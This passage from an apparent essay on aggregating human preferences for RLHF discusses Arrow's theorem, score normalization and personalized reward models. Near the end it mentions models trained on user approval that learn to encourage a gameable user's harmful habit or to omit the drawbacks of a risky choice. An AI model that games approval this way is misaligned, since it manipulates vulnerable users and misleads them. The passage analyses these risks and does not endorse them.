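*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes, too strongly, that no voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms. Voting rules used in practice usually violate the second condition, as the Borda count does. In the five-rater example, B beats A if C is an option and loses to A if it isn't. This is a defect, but it doesn't let one person decide every outcome.

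The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If raters give numerical scores on a common scale, the mean meets all four conditions. But the mean depends on the scale each rater uses. Suppose one rater scores P above Q by 0.1 and another scores Q above P by 0.2. The mean favors Q, but if the first rater used a scale ten times as wide, the mean would favor P, although neither rater's opinion had changed. If developers treat each rater's scale as arbitrary and allow no comparison between scales, the impossibility result applies again.

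Normalizing each evaluator's scores within a group of responses puts them on a common scale but violates the second condition. Suppose one evaluator gives response X a 2 and response Y a 1, and another gives X a 1 and Y a 2. X and Y tie. Adding a third response, which the first evaluator scores 10 and the second scores 1.5, puts Y ahead because it widens the spread of the first evaluator's scores, which shrinks the effect of that evaluator's preference for X.

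Arrow's conditions also do little to address neglect. As Mishra notes, a rule that lets two raters decide everything has no dictator in Arrow's sense. Dai and Fleisig argue that developers should ask which properties matter for the decision at hand rather than read Arrow's theorem as proof that public input is unworkable.

### Personalized models in place of one reward

Mishra recommends aligning models with particular groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for adapting them to each person. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want caveats, a combined reward favors directness for everyone, but a personalized model can satisfy both groups. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks.

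Training a model on each user's own ratings makes each user decisive for their own responses, but it also removes the protection that other people's judgments provide. When gameable users are rare and a policy can't recognize them, the other users' ratings keep it cautious with everyone. Without those ratings, the model would learn to encourage a gameable user's harmful habit. The notes about users in Williams and colleagues' experiments resemble the profiles that personalization relies on.

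Gârbacea accepts that a model with detailed knowledge of someone's values and vulnerabilities could manipulate that person, but replies that a combined reward also influences people, by imposing the majority's norms. As a safeguard, Gârbacea proposes letting tone, format and level of detail adapt freely, requiring extra protection for sensitive topics and vulnerable people, and keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

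This would rule out the worst cases, but only if something other than the user's approval enforces it. Enforcing it is hard. In the advice setting, the policy learned to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, and a user who likes short, upbeat answers could get the same omission as a matter of style. Deciding which drawbacks a response must mention to every user also requires combining the judgments of people who disagree, which is the original problem.
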